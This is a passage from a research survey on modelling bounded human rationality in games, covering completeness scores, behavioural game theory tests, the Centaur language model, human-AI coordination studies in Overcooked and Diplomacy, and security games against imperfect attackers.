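The resulting error is still hard to judge, because nobody can predict some behaviour from the available information. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be striking for stock prices but very weak for the movements of the planets. They propose a measure called completeness, which places a model between a naive rule, such as random guessing, and the best available predictor:

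$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{guess}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{guess}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Each *E* is a prediction error on held-out data. In one of their tests, people chose among three actions in 359 different games. Random guessing was wrong 66% of the time and the cognitive hierarchy model 49%. A table of the most common choice in each game was wrong 41% of the time, which is about the best possible. The model's completeness is therefore (66 − 49)/(66 − 41), or 68%, which means it eliminated about two thirds of the avoidable error in random guessing.

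The score depends on the games chosen as well as the model. The same model scored 97% on 175 games in which one action did much better than the others against a random opponent. For both scores, it predicted the level-1 action in every game, so the deeper levels had no effect.

Completeness also usually scores a theory at its best-fitting parameters. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) calls this fitted completeness and adds a stricter version that scores the theory over a distribution of parameter values. A theory that allows many badly fitting values scores lower on this version. A robot meeting a worker for the first time doesn't know his best-fitting β, so the stricter score is closer to the predictive accuracy it can expect.

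### Careless, shallow, or both?

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten earlier datasets with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices, and tested models on games they had not been fitted to. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium assigned zero probability to an action that at least one person chose, so they changed the equilibrium model to have players choose at random some of the time. Even with this change, Nash equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the datasets.

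Models that assume people choose noisily, such as quantal response equilibrium, predicted behavior better than models that limit steps of reasoning on about half the datasets, and worse on the others. The best predictor overall was quantal level-k, in which players choose noisily and also reason only a step or two ahead. This suggests that noisy choice and shallow reasoning are separate limits, and that a model with only one of them is incomplete.

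The fitted parameters are harder to interpret. For the cognitive hierarchy, Wright and Leyton-Brown put the average number of reasoning steps between 0.51 and 0.59, far below the default of 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues suggest. At 0.55, 58% of people would take no steps, compared with 22% at 1.5. The estimate is probably low partly because the model assumes that anyone who takes at least one step then chooses perfectly, so ordinary slips are counted as a failure to think. The best-fitting values for quantal level-k also made little sense as descriptions of reasoning. A version with noisy choice and a Poisson distribution of levels predicted better with fewer parameters.

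### A test on 2,416 games

Together, these datasets covered only 142 games, many of which researchers had designed to make a particular point. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, used a computer to generate 2,416 two-by-two games with payoffs from 1 to 50 points, counting each game twice, once from each player's side. They recruited 4,900 people online, and 4,673 finished. Those who finished each played 20 different games, with a new partner every time and no feedback until the end, which gave 93,460 decisions.

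The best available predictor here was a neural network that read a game's eight payoffs and predicted the share of people who would choose each row. It defines 100% completeness. Zhu and colleagues compared it with theories that combine noisy choice, limited steps of reasoning and risk aversion, which means accepting a lower average payoff to avoid uncertainty. They fitted each theory twice, once with the same parameters for every game and once with parameters that could vary from game to game:

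| Model | Same parameters for all games | Parameters vary with the game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | |
| Level 1, noise, risk aversion | 82% | 91% |
| Level 2, noise, risk aversion | 79% | 87% |
| Level 2, with a separate belief about the other's noise | 86% | 96% |
| Quantal response, with the same addition | 86% | 95% |
| Mixture of levels, with the same addition | | 97% |

Within each column, models that count steps of reasoning and models that assume a noisy equilibrium perform similarly, as long as the model allows people to believe that others are more or less noisy than themselves. Letting the parameters vary with the game makes a bigger difference.

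The 24% completeness that Zhu and colleagues reported for Nash equilibrium in their 2024 preprint is generous. They explain that it is based only on how well the predictions correlate with behaviour. For the other models, they averaged that measure with one based on squared error. The equilibrium's squared error was 0.163, compared with 0.088 for random guessing and 0.007 for the network, which would put its completeness at about −94% on squared error alone. The equilibrium usually predicts that everyone will choose the same row, so its error is very large when people don't.

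The network seems to predict almost as well as any model could. With about 39 decisions per game, chance alone would produce a squared error of roughly 0.004 in the observed shares. By this rough calculation, a perfect predictor would score only about 104% on this scale.

### How the network supplies the parameters

The models in the right-hand column still use the logit rule. For the level-2 version, the calculation for each game runs as follows:

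1. One network reads the eight payoffs and outputs a value of β for the player's own choice.
2. A second network reads the same payoffs and outputs the β that the player attributes to the other person.
3. The logit rule, with the second β, predicts how the other person will respond to someone who picks rows at random.
4. That prediction gives the expected value of each row, and the logit rule with the first β turns the values into a probability of choosing each.
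5. Training compares this probability with the share of people who chose the row, and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference.

With two options, a freely chosen β can match almost any share of choices, so a good fit to the training games would not be evidence for the model. Haile and colleagues found the same problem with unrestricted errors. The 96% is informative because Zhu and colleagues measured it on games the networks had not seen, where the networks could succeed only if they had learned how β depends on the payoffs.

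Most of the improvement came from the player's own β. β averaged 9.3 for people's own choices and 1.1 for the choices they expected from others, so in the model, people expect others to choose much more randomly than they do themselves. People may really believe this, or the lower value may only reduce the weight that the formula gives to predictions about the other player.

A designer therefore cannot describe how rational a worker is with a single value of β. A β measured on one task is a poor guide to behavior on a task that is much harder to work out, even when the payoffs are in the same units. A robot needs at least a rule for how β falls as choices get harder.

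### What makes a game hard

To find such a rule, Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the games that go with a low β. They used a regression that drops unhelpful features and combined the seven that remained into an index of complexity. Two features had the most weight. The index rose with how much more the player could win than the other person, and it fell if some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. More variable payoffs, a larger top prize and more steps of reasoning needed to reach a stable answer also raised the index. Asymmetry between the players' payoffs lowered it slightly.

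The seventh feature, excess dissimilarity, measures how far a player has to trade off one case against another. If the rows pay *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, it is

$$\frac{|a-c| + |b-d|}{2} - \left|\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{c+d}{2}\right|$$

In the original warehouse game, this is 0 for the worker, because keeping to the lane is better by one point whatever the robot does. It is 2 for the robot, because the short aisle is better in one case and worse in the other.

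In a follow-up with 1,008 new people and 500 new games, people took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure that they had chosen well (0.24). In these games, their choices also depended less on the difference in expected payoff. The models' predictions remained accurate when Zhu and colleagues fitted them to the first experiment and tested them on the second. The squared error was 0.0160 for the level-2 model with fixed parameters, 0.0081 for the mixture with varying ones, and 0.0073 for the unrestricted network.

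These correlations are modest, and the index explains only a third of the variation in β between games, so the networks learned much that the seven features don't capture. The follow-up also used the same game generator and recruited people from the same website. It therefore tested predictions for new games of the same kind, which are easier to predict than a different kind of interaction.

The experiment is narrow in other ways. All the participants were in the United States and could earn a bonus of at most 50 cents. They had two options in each game and played it once, so the data contain no learning and no history between partners. Zhu and colleagues left out games with no pure-strategy equilibrium, such as matching pennies. They also modelled the average of many people. A worker who cuts across on 30% of trips would look the same in their data as a workforce in which 30% of people always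 do so, although a robot should treat them differently.

### When a flexible predictor fails

The unrestricted network beat every theory in that study, but it had plenty of data and the test games resembled the training games. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, examined how well models predict choices in situations unlike those they were trained on. They collected data from 44 groups of people who had been asked what guaranteed sum they would value as much as a given lottery. These people were making individual choices, not playing games, but the problem of transfer is the same.

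Two machine-learning methods beat the economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups when all the predictors were fitted and tested within one group, though not by much. Prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, had an error on average 6% higher than that of a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Fitting on one group and testing on another changed the ranking. In the worst 5% of these transfers, the random forest's error was at least 6.4 times the best achievable in the new group, compared with 2.6 times for prospect theory.

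A small example from their paper shows why. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility can match this with some degree of risk aversion, and a decision tree can match it by always predicting $3. Now the lottery changes to a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, which people value at $11. Expected utility, with the same risk aversion, predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3. The tree was fitted only to the first lottery and lacks expected utility's assumption about how one lottery relates to another.

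The difference disappeared when Andrews and colleagues compared people from 30 countries who had valued nearly the same lotteries. Flexible methods therefore seem to predict new people about as well as theories do, and to do worse mainly on new problems. If this carries over to our example, a predictor trained in one warehouse should work about as well as a theory in another warehouse with the same layout, but less well after somebody moves the shelves. More varied training narrows the gap, as it did when Andrews and colleagues fitted the methods to three groups instead of one.

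Theories can also be too flexible. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) argues that a good theory should fit real behaviour and rule out conceivable behaviour that doesn't occur. It therefore measures both a theory's completeness and its restrictiveness, which is how badly the theory fits invented data. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) finds signs of a trade-off between the two, with machine-learning methods generally scoring high on completeness because they are flexible.

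### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur is much more flexible. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who presented it in *Nature* in 2025, trained a large language model on transcripts of psychology experiments to predict what a participant will do next. They described it as a general model of human cognition, meant to cover many kinds of task.

A later test gives some support to the claim that Centaur generalizes to new tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than the language model it was built on, by 0.28 standard deviations on average, with a standard error of 0.10. The team includes Centaur's developers, and the comparison doesn't show whether Centaur would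 predict people better than a theory designed for each task.

The same paper reports that, in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, training a raw language model to be a chat assistant made it worse at predicting human responses. The decline averaged 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In the Qwen family, the decline from instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human errors that the raw model had learned.

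Centaur's critics mostly object to calling it a model of cognition. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), it models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people had produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) considers a task where some people plan ahead using their knowledge of where each choice leads, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces the distribution of people between these strategies but has no explicit mechanism for the planning. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) rejects the claim that Centaur is domain-general. It describes Centaur's environment as a sequence of text translated from the original experiment. To use Centaur in a warehouse, someone or something would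 first have to describe the scene in words.

The lack of a mechanism matters more for some systems than for others. A robot that only has to avoid a worker needs just a good forecast of what he will do, but a robot meant to help him also needs an explanation of his mistakes. A theory that specifies the limits on people's reasoning at least offers an explanation that someone can check, although Wright and Leyton-Brown's odd parameter values show that such a theory can predict well for the wrong reasons.

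### Moving to a different kind of game

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether behavioral profiles transfer to new games, both within one type of interaction and between types. One language model read records of people's past play and scored each person on traits such as how sharply they stop contributing after others free-ride. Another language model then played new games with those profiles in its prompt. In some games players paid into a shared fund, and in others they bargained three ways. In a third kind, they requested a sum of money and could earn a bonus, for example by requesting exactly one unit less than the other player.

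The test games had new rules and new participants. In the scores below, 0 means the simulation did only as well as an uninformed guess, and 100 means it came as close to the human results as a second group of people typically would.

| Type of game | No profile | Best single trait | All traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Money requests | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

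One well-chosen trait did at least as well as a full description. But profiles from one type of game were unreliable in another. Profiles from the shared-fund and bargaining games improved the simulation of money requests, but profiles from money requests lowered the shared-fund score to −68, much worse than using no profile. This is probably because a single money request is weak evidence of how someone reacts to free riders.

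Even within the money-request game, the profiles improved predictions only on a score that pools many payoff rules. When Na and colleagues checked the predictions for each rule separately, the simulation without profiles did better. The profiles had helped to reproduce how often people make each request overall, but not how those requests vary with the rules. A designer who wants to know how people will respond to a particular change needs to predict that variation.

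Transfer is also uneven when the players are language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a model of both goals and errors to their play in one game and used it to predict their choices in another. This generally worked at least as well as assuming that the players perfectly pursued the goals in their instructions. But predictions of the group's overall results improved for some pairs of games and got worse for others.

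### Predicting one person

Most of these tests measure how well models predict a group's behaviour, but a robot usually interacts with one person. Binz and colleagues tested whether personal details improve predictions by adding each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results to the prompt, where available. Accuracy changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, which is negligible. The change was just as small in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

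People's earlier choices may be more informative. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), a language model inferred a person's type from their choices in some games and used it to predict their choice in another. Its error was between 0.94 and 1.24 times that of a machine-learning method that also had data on how other people played the target game, so it came close without that data. However, these figures use the best version of the language-model method for each game, and a ratio doesn't show how accurate either predictor was.

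A robot would probably learn more about a new colleague from watching him work than from reading his personnel file. It would need many observations, though, because Turocy's simulations showed that β is hard to estimate from a few dozen choices.

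## Do AI systems cooperate better with people when they are trained on a model of human behaviour?

Some of the strongest game-playing programs trained without learning from people. They used self-play, in which an AI system plays against copies of itself, and reached or passed the level of the best human players in chess, Go and poker. Self-play works in those games because they are contests. If it worked everywhere, a robot would not need even an accurate model of the worker.

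### Why self-play is enough in some games

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Let *x\** and *y\** be the players' equilibrium strategies and *u(x, y)* the first player's expected payoff. Since *y\** is the second player's best response to *x\**, no other reply leaves the first player with less. For every *y*, then,

$$u(x^*, y) \ge u(x^*, y^*)$$

A player who has learned *x\** gets at least the equilibrium payoff on average against any opponent, human or program. In a balanced game, this means not losing on average. With enough computing power, self-play can find such a strategy without any data about people. An opponent's mistakes can't hurt the player, though the player may miss chances to profit from them.

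Now suppose that the two players share one payoff. The best response *y\** is then the reply that gives both of them the most, and the inequality turns round:

$$u(x^*, y) \le u(x^*, y^*)$$

In a joint task, anything unexpected the partner does leaves the team no better off, and often worse off. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives small examples of a contest and a joint task. In the contest, an AI system that expects 3 points gets 7 when the person errs. In the joint task, it expects 8 points and gets 1, the worst possible result.

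An AI system trained by self-play can fail with a person even when the person makes no mistake. Two warehouse robots that meet in an aisle can pass if both keep left or if both keep right. If self-play settles on left, the robot will pass its copies every time but block every worker who keeps right. Carroll and colleagues mention that agents trained together on the cooperative card game Hanabi used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

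The number of possible habits, or conventions, of this kind grows quickly. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a game in which four agents must reach four different goals, which can be divided among them in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 when playing with copies of themselves, but only 77 with agents trained in exactly the same way from a different random start.

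### Cooking with a model of the other cook

Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test whether training an AI system on a model of human behaviour helps it cooperate with people. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish. Each soup earns the team 20 points. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks collide, and in another neither cook can make a soup alone.

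The researchers recorded people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a small neural network to predict a player's next action from the current situation, a method called behaviour cloning. They then had an agent learn, by trial and error, to score as highly as possible with this network as its partner. They trained other agents by self-play or within a population of agents.

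In the first test, the partner was a second model that imitated people, trained on the other half of the recordings. The self-play agents did far worse with this partner than with copies of themselves, and struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

Then 60 people played, each with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two kinds in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two kitchens. Its overall advantage over both was statistically significant, though smaller than in the first test. Carroll and colleagues suspect the advantage was smaller because people worked out how to handle the self-play agents, which the imitation couldn't do.

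The self-play agents failed mostly because they stuck to fixed habits. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and could either lead or follow.

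A model of human behaviour can also hurt cooperation when it doesn't match the partner. Carroll and colleagues built a planning program that worked well when it had an exact model of its partner. But it sometimes got stuck in loops when it planned with one imitation of human players and played with another, even though both imitations came from the same kind of data.

They also considered another explanation for their main result, that the imitation helped only because its erratic behaviour exposed the agent to more situations, not because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the performance that self-play loses.

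### Diplomacy: staying close to human play

Diplomacy is far larger than Overcooked, which has two players and six possible actions per step. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move their units at the same time, and one player's units can support another's. A player almost always needs allies to win. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. The zero-sum guarantee doesn't apply, because it holds only for two-player games and in Diplomacy two players can combine against a third.

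*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, a single agent built on human data lost badly among six copies of DORA, but a single DORA did no better than average among agents built on human data. DORA had learned a strategy that worked well among copies of itself but differed radically from human play.

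Pure imitation has the opposite weakness, because it copies people's blunders along with their conventions, and usually plays worse than the people it imitates. In 2022 Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called piKL. The agent looks for a good move but pays a penalty for straying from human play. Player *i* maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

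Here π<sub>i</sub> gives the probabilities of the player's own moves, π<sub>−i</sub> those of the other players' moves, and τ<sub>i</sub> those that a model imitating human players predicts. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Ortega and Braun derived the logit rule from the same trade-off, so the solution has the same form, with λ in place of 1/β and τ<sub>i</sub> as the starting probabilities.

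Suppose people choose move A 70% of the time and move B 30%, although B is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the agent chooses B 32% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ at 0.1 it chooses B 54% of the time, and with λ at 0.01 almost always. The agent never chooses a move that people never make, however much it is worth, and its probability of making a large blunder falls quickly as λ decreases.

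Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced the single λ with a range of values, so that their agent, Diplodocus, models some players as following human habits closely and others as calculating more. Diplodocus itself plays with a low λ. They also used the method throughout self-play training, so the agent learned to evaluate positions assuming that human-like players would play the rest of the game.

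Two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, so an even share of the score was 14.3%. The people didn't know which player was the agent.

| Agent (50 games each) | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Best response to imitated people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
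| DORA (self-play only) | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

(The margins are one standard error, and the ranks allow for the strength of the opponents.)

The three agents that used human data finished far above DORA. The agent in the third row uses essentially Carroll and colleagues' method, and the tournament was too small to show a clear difference between it and Diplodocus. In a larger set of games against a mixture of AI agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, while the best response to imitated people scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only against an imitation of people comes to rely on blunders that real players seldom make.

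An agent that started from human play and then trained by self-play did not do well either. It scored 15% in the same games, and its predictions of human moves got worse as training went on. The human data had to influence the agent throughout training.

### Varied partners instead of human data

Carroll and colleagues' doubt about their own result led to a rival approach, which Strouse and colleagues (2021) call Fictitious Co-Play. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, they trained multiple self-play agents and saved copies of each at several stages of training. They then trained a new agent to do well with all of these partners, which followed different conventions and included clumsy early copies. In Overcooked, the new agent scored significantly higher with people than self-play agents did, and also higher than an agent trained with a human model. People also preferred it.

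This is strong evidence that a cooperative agent doesn't always need human data. But all the partners wanted to maximise the score. Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, added tomatoes to the game and considered a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignored this preference and put onions in the same pot, which made the soup worthless. Yu and colleagues trained their agent with partners that had hidden preferences, such as a reward for handling one ingredient, so that it had to learn to accommodate them.

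Researchers have since found many other ways to vary the partners. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trained agents to follow distinct conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people scored higher on average with the resulting agent than with an expert human partner. GAMMA (Liang et al., 2024) learns a generative model from recorded games and uses it to produce new partners.

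Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, went a step further and let the agent work out during play what type of partner it has. Their program sorts the recorded play of artificial agents into *K* types and gives each type *c* a weight. After every action of the partner, it updates the weights in two steps:

$$w_c \leftarrow \frac{w_c\,p_c^{\,\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j^{\,\eta}}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

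where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability that type *c* would have acted that way. With η at 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step keeps every type in play. With four types and α at 0.04, for instance, no weight falls below 0.01, so the program can change its mind quickly when the partner changes strategy. When Li and colleagues removed this step and switched the partner halfway through a game, the agent stayed attached to the first partner's type and its score fell. In a study that recruited 119 people, teams with the full agent scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or with an agent trained on a varied population.

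State blocking, a method that Kang and colleagues proposed in May 2026, produces a variety of training partners with very little computation. A partner loses points for entering certain states, such as one corner of the kitchen, so it learns a detour. Blocking different states produces competent partners with different habits. The program gradually avoids blocking anything essential, such as the place where the plates are, because the agent learns little from a partner that can't do the job. In the game with four goals, an agent trained this way scored 957 with unfamiliar partners, while one trained by self-play scored 77. Kang and colleagues also had 40 people play with seven kinds of agent in five kitchens. The state-blocking agent scored highest in all five and collided least with people.

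These studies tested the agent in a kitchen it had trained in or, at least for most methods, a very similar one. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchen as well. Their method, CECP, trains partners across thousands of generated layouts and then trains an agent with those partners, also across layouts. They tested the agent with 73 people in two kitchens it had never trained in. It scored significantly higher than agents from five other methods, including four whose agents had trained in those kitchens.

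Earlier work by Kunal Jha and colleagues had shown that training on varied layouts helps even a self-play agent cooperate better with people, much as Carroll and colleagues had guessed. But varied layouts don't fully substitute for varied partners. In a simple task where two agents have to meet at the same goal, agents trained by self-play across layouts earned about half as much as CECP when tested with new goal positions and new partners.

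### When both sides adapt

A worker who finds that the robot always waits will start to go first. If the robot has meanwhile learned to go first, they meet in the aisle. Most of the training partners described above don't adapt like this, because their strategies are fixed before the agent trains with them.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a kitchen game with three recipes. Each cook has to contribute one ingredient to the same recipe, without talking, over several games in a row. Training two adaptive agents together doesn't help them much with new partners, because they develop private signals. Such pairs succeeded every time with each other but only 19% of the time with partners from other training runs.

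NestRL trains in layers, following the levels of reasoning in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDPs:

1. Level-0 partners each stick to one recipe.
2. Level-1 agents train with these fixed partners and learn to watch and follow. In 86% of games, they commit to a recipe only after the partner has.
3. A level-2 agent trains with the level-1 agents, which no longer change their training but do react to what it does. Since they wait, it learns to take the lead, and commits first in 80% of games.

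Agents trained only with level-0 partners succeeded about 95% of the time with such partners, but only 35% to 63% of the time with partners that adapt. Layered training raised success with adaptive partners to between 68% and 92%, but this comparison favours the layered agents because they had trained with the same sort of partner. A study with 25 people is more informative. Participants completed 80% of their games with the NestRL agent and 52% with an agent trained by an earlier adaptive method, and the NestRL teams improved from one game to the next while the others didn't. The sample is small, and Biswas and colleagues compared NestRL with only one other agent in the human study.

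### Stand-ins for people

Many results in this field come from tests without any people. In *BCR-DRL* (2024), for example, the "human" partners in Overcooked are models trained to imitate the players in games that Carroll and colleagues recorded. Zhang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues also use such models, alongside tests with people. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on only three to five recorded games per kitchen. These models don't learn during a game, and a new method can do well with them by suiting the habits of a few dozen people who played in 2019.

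Tests with artificial partners can also rank the methods wrongly. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents in a ring-shaped kitchen, first with artificial partners that had hidden preferences and then with 36 people. The CooT agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, that takes its last few games with a partner as input and predicts the best reply.

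| Agent | Score with artificial partners | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Trained with a deliberately varied population | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| Imitation of well-adapted agents | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| Trained with assumed human biases (Yu and colleagues' method) | 41.1 | 40.5 |

The agent trained with assumed biases had the highest average with artificial partners, though not by a meaningful margin, and the lowest with people. The artificial partners came from the same method as its training partners, so that test suited it. The biases a designer thinks of may not be the ones people have. Hidden preferences can still be useful in training, since CooT learned from partners produced in the same way.

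In tests with people, Strouse and colleagues found that agents trained with varied partners cooperated better than agents trained with a human model. The newer Overcooked studies compare one form of variety with another, and none of them had people play with an agent trained on a human model like Carroll and colleagues'. The evidence against human models in Overcooked therefore comes largely from comparisons with an imitation model that Carroll and colleagues chose because it was the simplest they could build. A better human model might work as well as varied partners, or improve results when added to them.

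### Does the model have to be explicit?

The methods without human data still contain assumptions about how partners fall short of optimal behaviour. Fictitious Co-Play includes partners that haven't finished learning, state blocking includes partners that avoid the best route, and NestRL includes partners that reason only one step. A designer who chooses such partners is specifying a model of bounded rationality through examples rather than a formula. These studies show that the agent doesn't need to be given the model in a form it can consult.

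An AI system may learn a model of human behaviour without being given one. The CECP agent has to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it can't do well without predicting its partner's move. Zhang and colleagues found that it predicted people's movements better than chance. They could also tell from its internal activity whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. With human partners, the same measure roughly matched how much experience they said they had with the game. The agent also acted on this information. With a skilled partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to finish the soup. With an unskilled partner, it walked to the pot that needed only one more onion. Removing the prediction task lowered its scores with unfamiliar artificial partners.

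Building a partner model into the agent's design seems to matter less than the choice of training partners. Biswas and colleagues trained six designs in layers. A design that predicts the partner's observations and actions succeeded with adaptive partners 70% of the time, while one with no partner model, only a memory of earlier games, succeeded 87% of the time. The best design, at 92%, was a variant of the predictive one, so predicting the partner doesn't necessarily hurt performance.

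Explicit knowledge about people can still be useful when a system has no chance to train. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, had 96 people play 3,456 short games in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Players earned 50 points for going first and lost points for changing speed. A collision cost the driver 100 points and the pedestrian 150. In games that went well, one player pressed on while the other yielded, and it became clear early who would go first. This was usually the player with the better starting position or speed.

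Yang and colleagues wrote these regularities into a language model's instructions. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small, fast program to copy its decisions. When this program played with people, the pair's combined score was almost four times the score with basic instructions, and 43% higher than when people played with each other.

However, the program based on the written norms scored only 12% higher than one based on a simpler instruction to put avoiding collisions first, which by the same figures also beat pairs of people by about 28%. Telling the model to work out the other player's intentions before acting did worse than either. The program based on the norms also beat programs that imitated the recorded games, but only when programs played each other. In this game, most of the gain came from caution, and the norms added to it mainly by keeping the program from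 yielding too often.

Training with varied partners can't replace human data when there are too many conventions to cover. Ten independent habits with two versions each make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make about a million. A kitchen game has few enough conventions that a varied set of partners will include something close to what a person does. That probably isn't true of Diplomacy, and it certainly isn't true of a language, because self-play would never arrive at English. Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that methods without human data had not yet competed with people in large cooperative games, and the 2026 studies of varied partners that I have described use only small games.

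## Does modelling an opponent's limits help, and can such models be used against people?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes can't hurt a player who sticks to the equilibrium. Most real conflicts are not zero-sum, so an opponent's mistakes can do harm. For example, a thief may care little about a building whose loss would ruin its owner, so a thief who targets it by mistake can do more damage than one who chooses well.

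Security games describe this kind of conflict. A defender spreads a few guards over many targets, and an attacker picks one target. Because the attacker can watch for weeks before striking, the defender places the guards at random, with chosen probabilities. The attacker can learn how often each target has a guard, but not where the guards will be on the day. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. How well the attacker chooses matters more here than how many steps of reasoning the attacker takes, because the attacker doesn't have to guess what the defender is thinking.

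### One guard and two gates

In an invented example, one guard protects two gates. The attacker would rather get through gate A, but the defender would lose far more if the attacker got through gate B.

| | Attacker's payoff, no guard | Attacker's payoff, guard there | Defender's loss, no guard | Defender's loss, guard there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gate B | 1 | −1 | 10 | 0 |

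Let *x* be the probability that the guard stands at gate A. Gate A is then worth 3 − 4*x* to the attacker and gate B is worth 2*x* − 1. The defender expects to lose 2(1 − *x*) from an attack on A and 10*x* from an attack on B.

A perfect attacker chooses A as long as *x* is below two thirds. The defender's best plan against him is to guard A just under two thirds of the time, which keeps him at A and limits the average loss to 0.67. But this plan makes the two gates almost equally attractive. An attacker who follows logit choice will go to each about half the time, and because gate B usually has no guard, the average loss rises to 3.67.

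If the defender knows that the attacker's β is 1, the expected loss is

$$L(x) = 2(1-x)\,p + 10x\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4-6x)}}$$

where *p* is the probability of an attack on A. The loss is lowest, at 1.56, when *x* is about 0.30. The guard now spends most of the time at the gate that the attacker usually avoids, because a rare mistake there would be so expensive.

### Do people attack like this?

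Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California had already helped to build ARMOR, a program that plans random patrols at Los Angeles airport on the assumption that attackers are perfectly rational. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested that assumption in an online game based on the airport's eight terminals. Three guards protected eight gates, and each player chose one gate to attack after seeing every gate's reward, its penalty and the probability of meeting a guard. At one gate, which was guarded 59% of the time, players earned 8 points for a successful attack and −3 for getting caught, with each point worth a cent.

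The researchers compared ten defence plans in seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 people facing each plan in each set. The three plans that assumed some form of logit choice each earned the defender significantly more than a worst-case plan in all seven sets, and more than the plan for a perfect attacker in six.

They also beat COBRA, the previous leader, in five sets. COBRA prepares for attacks on any target that is nearly the best for the attacker, and neglects the rest. In one set it guarded a gate at most 5% of the time, because an attacker there could gain only 1 point but lose 10. About 10% of people attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time they succeeded.

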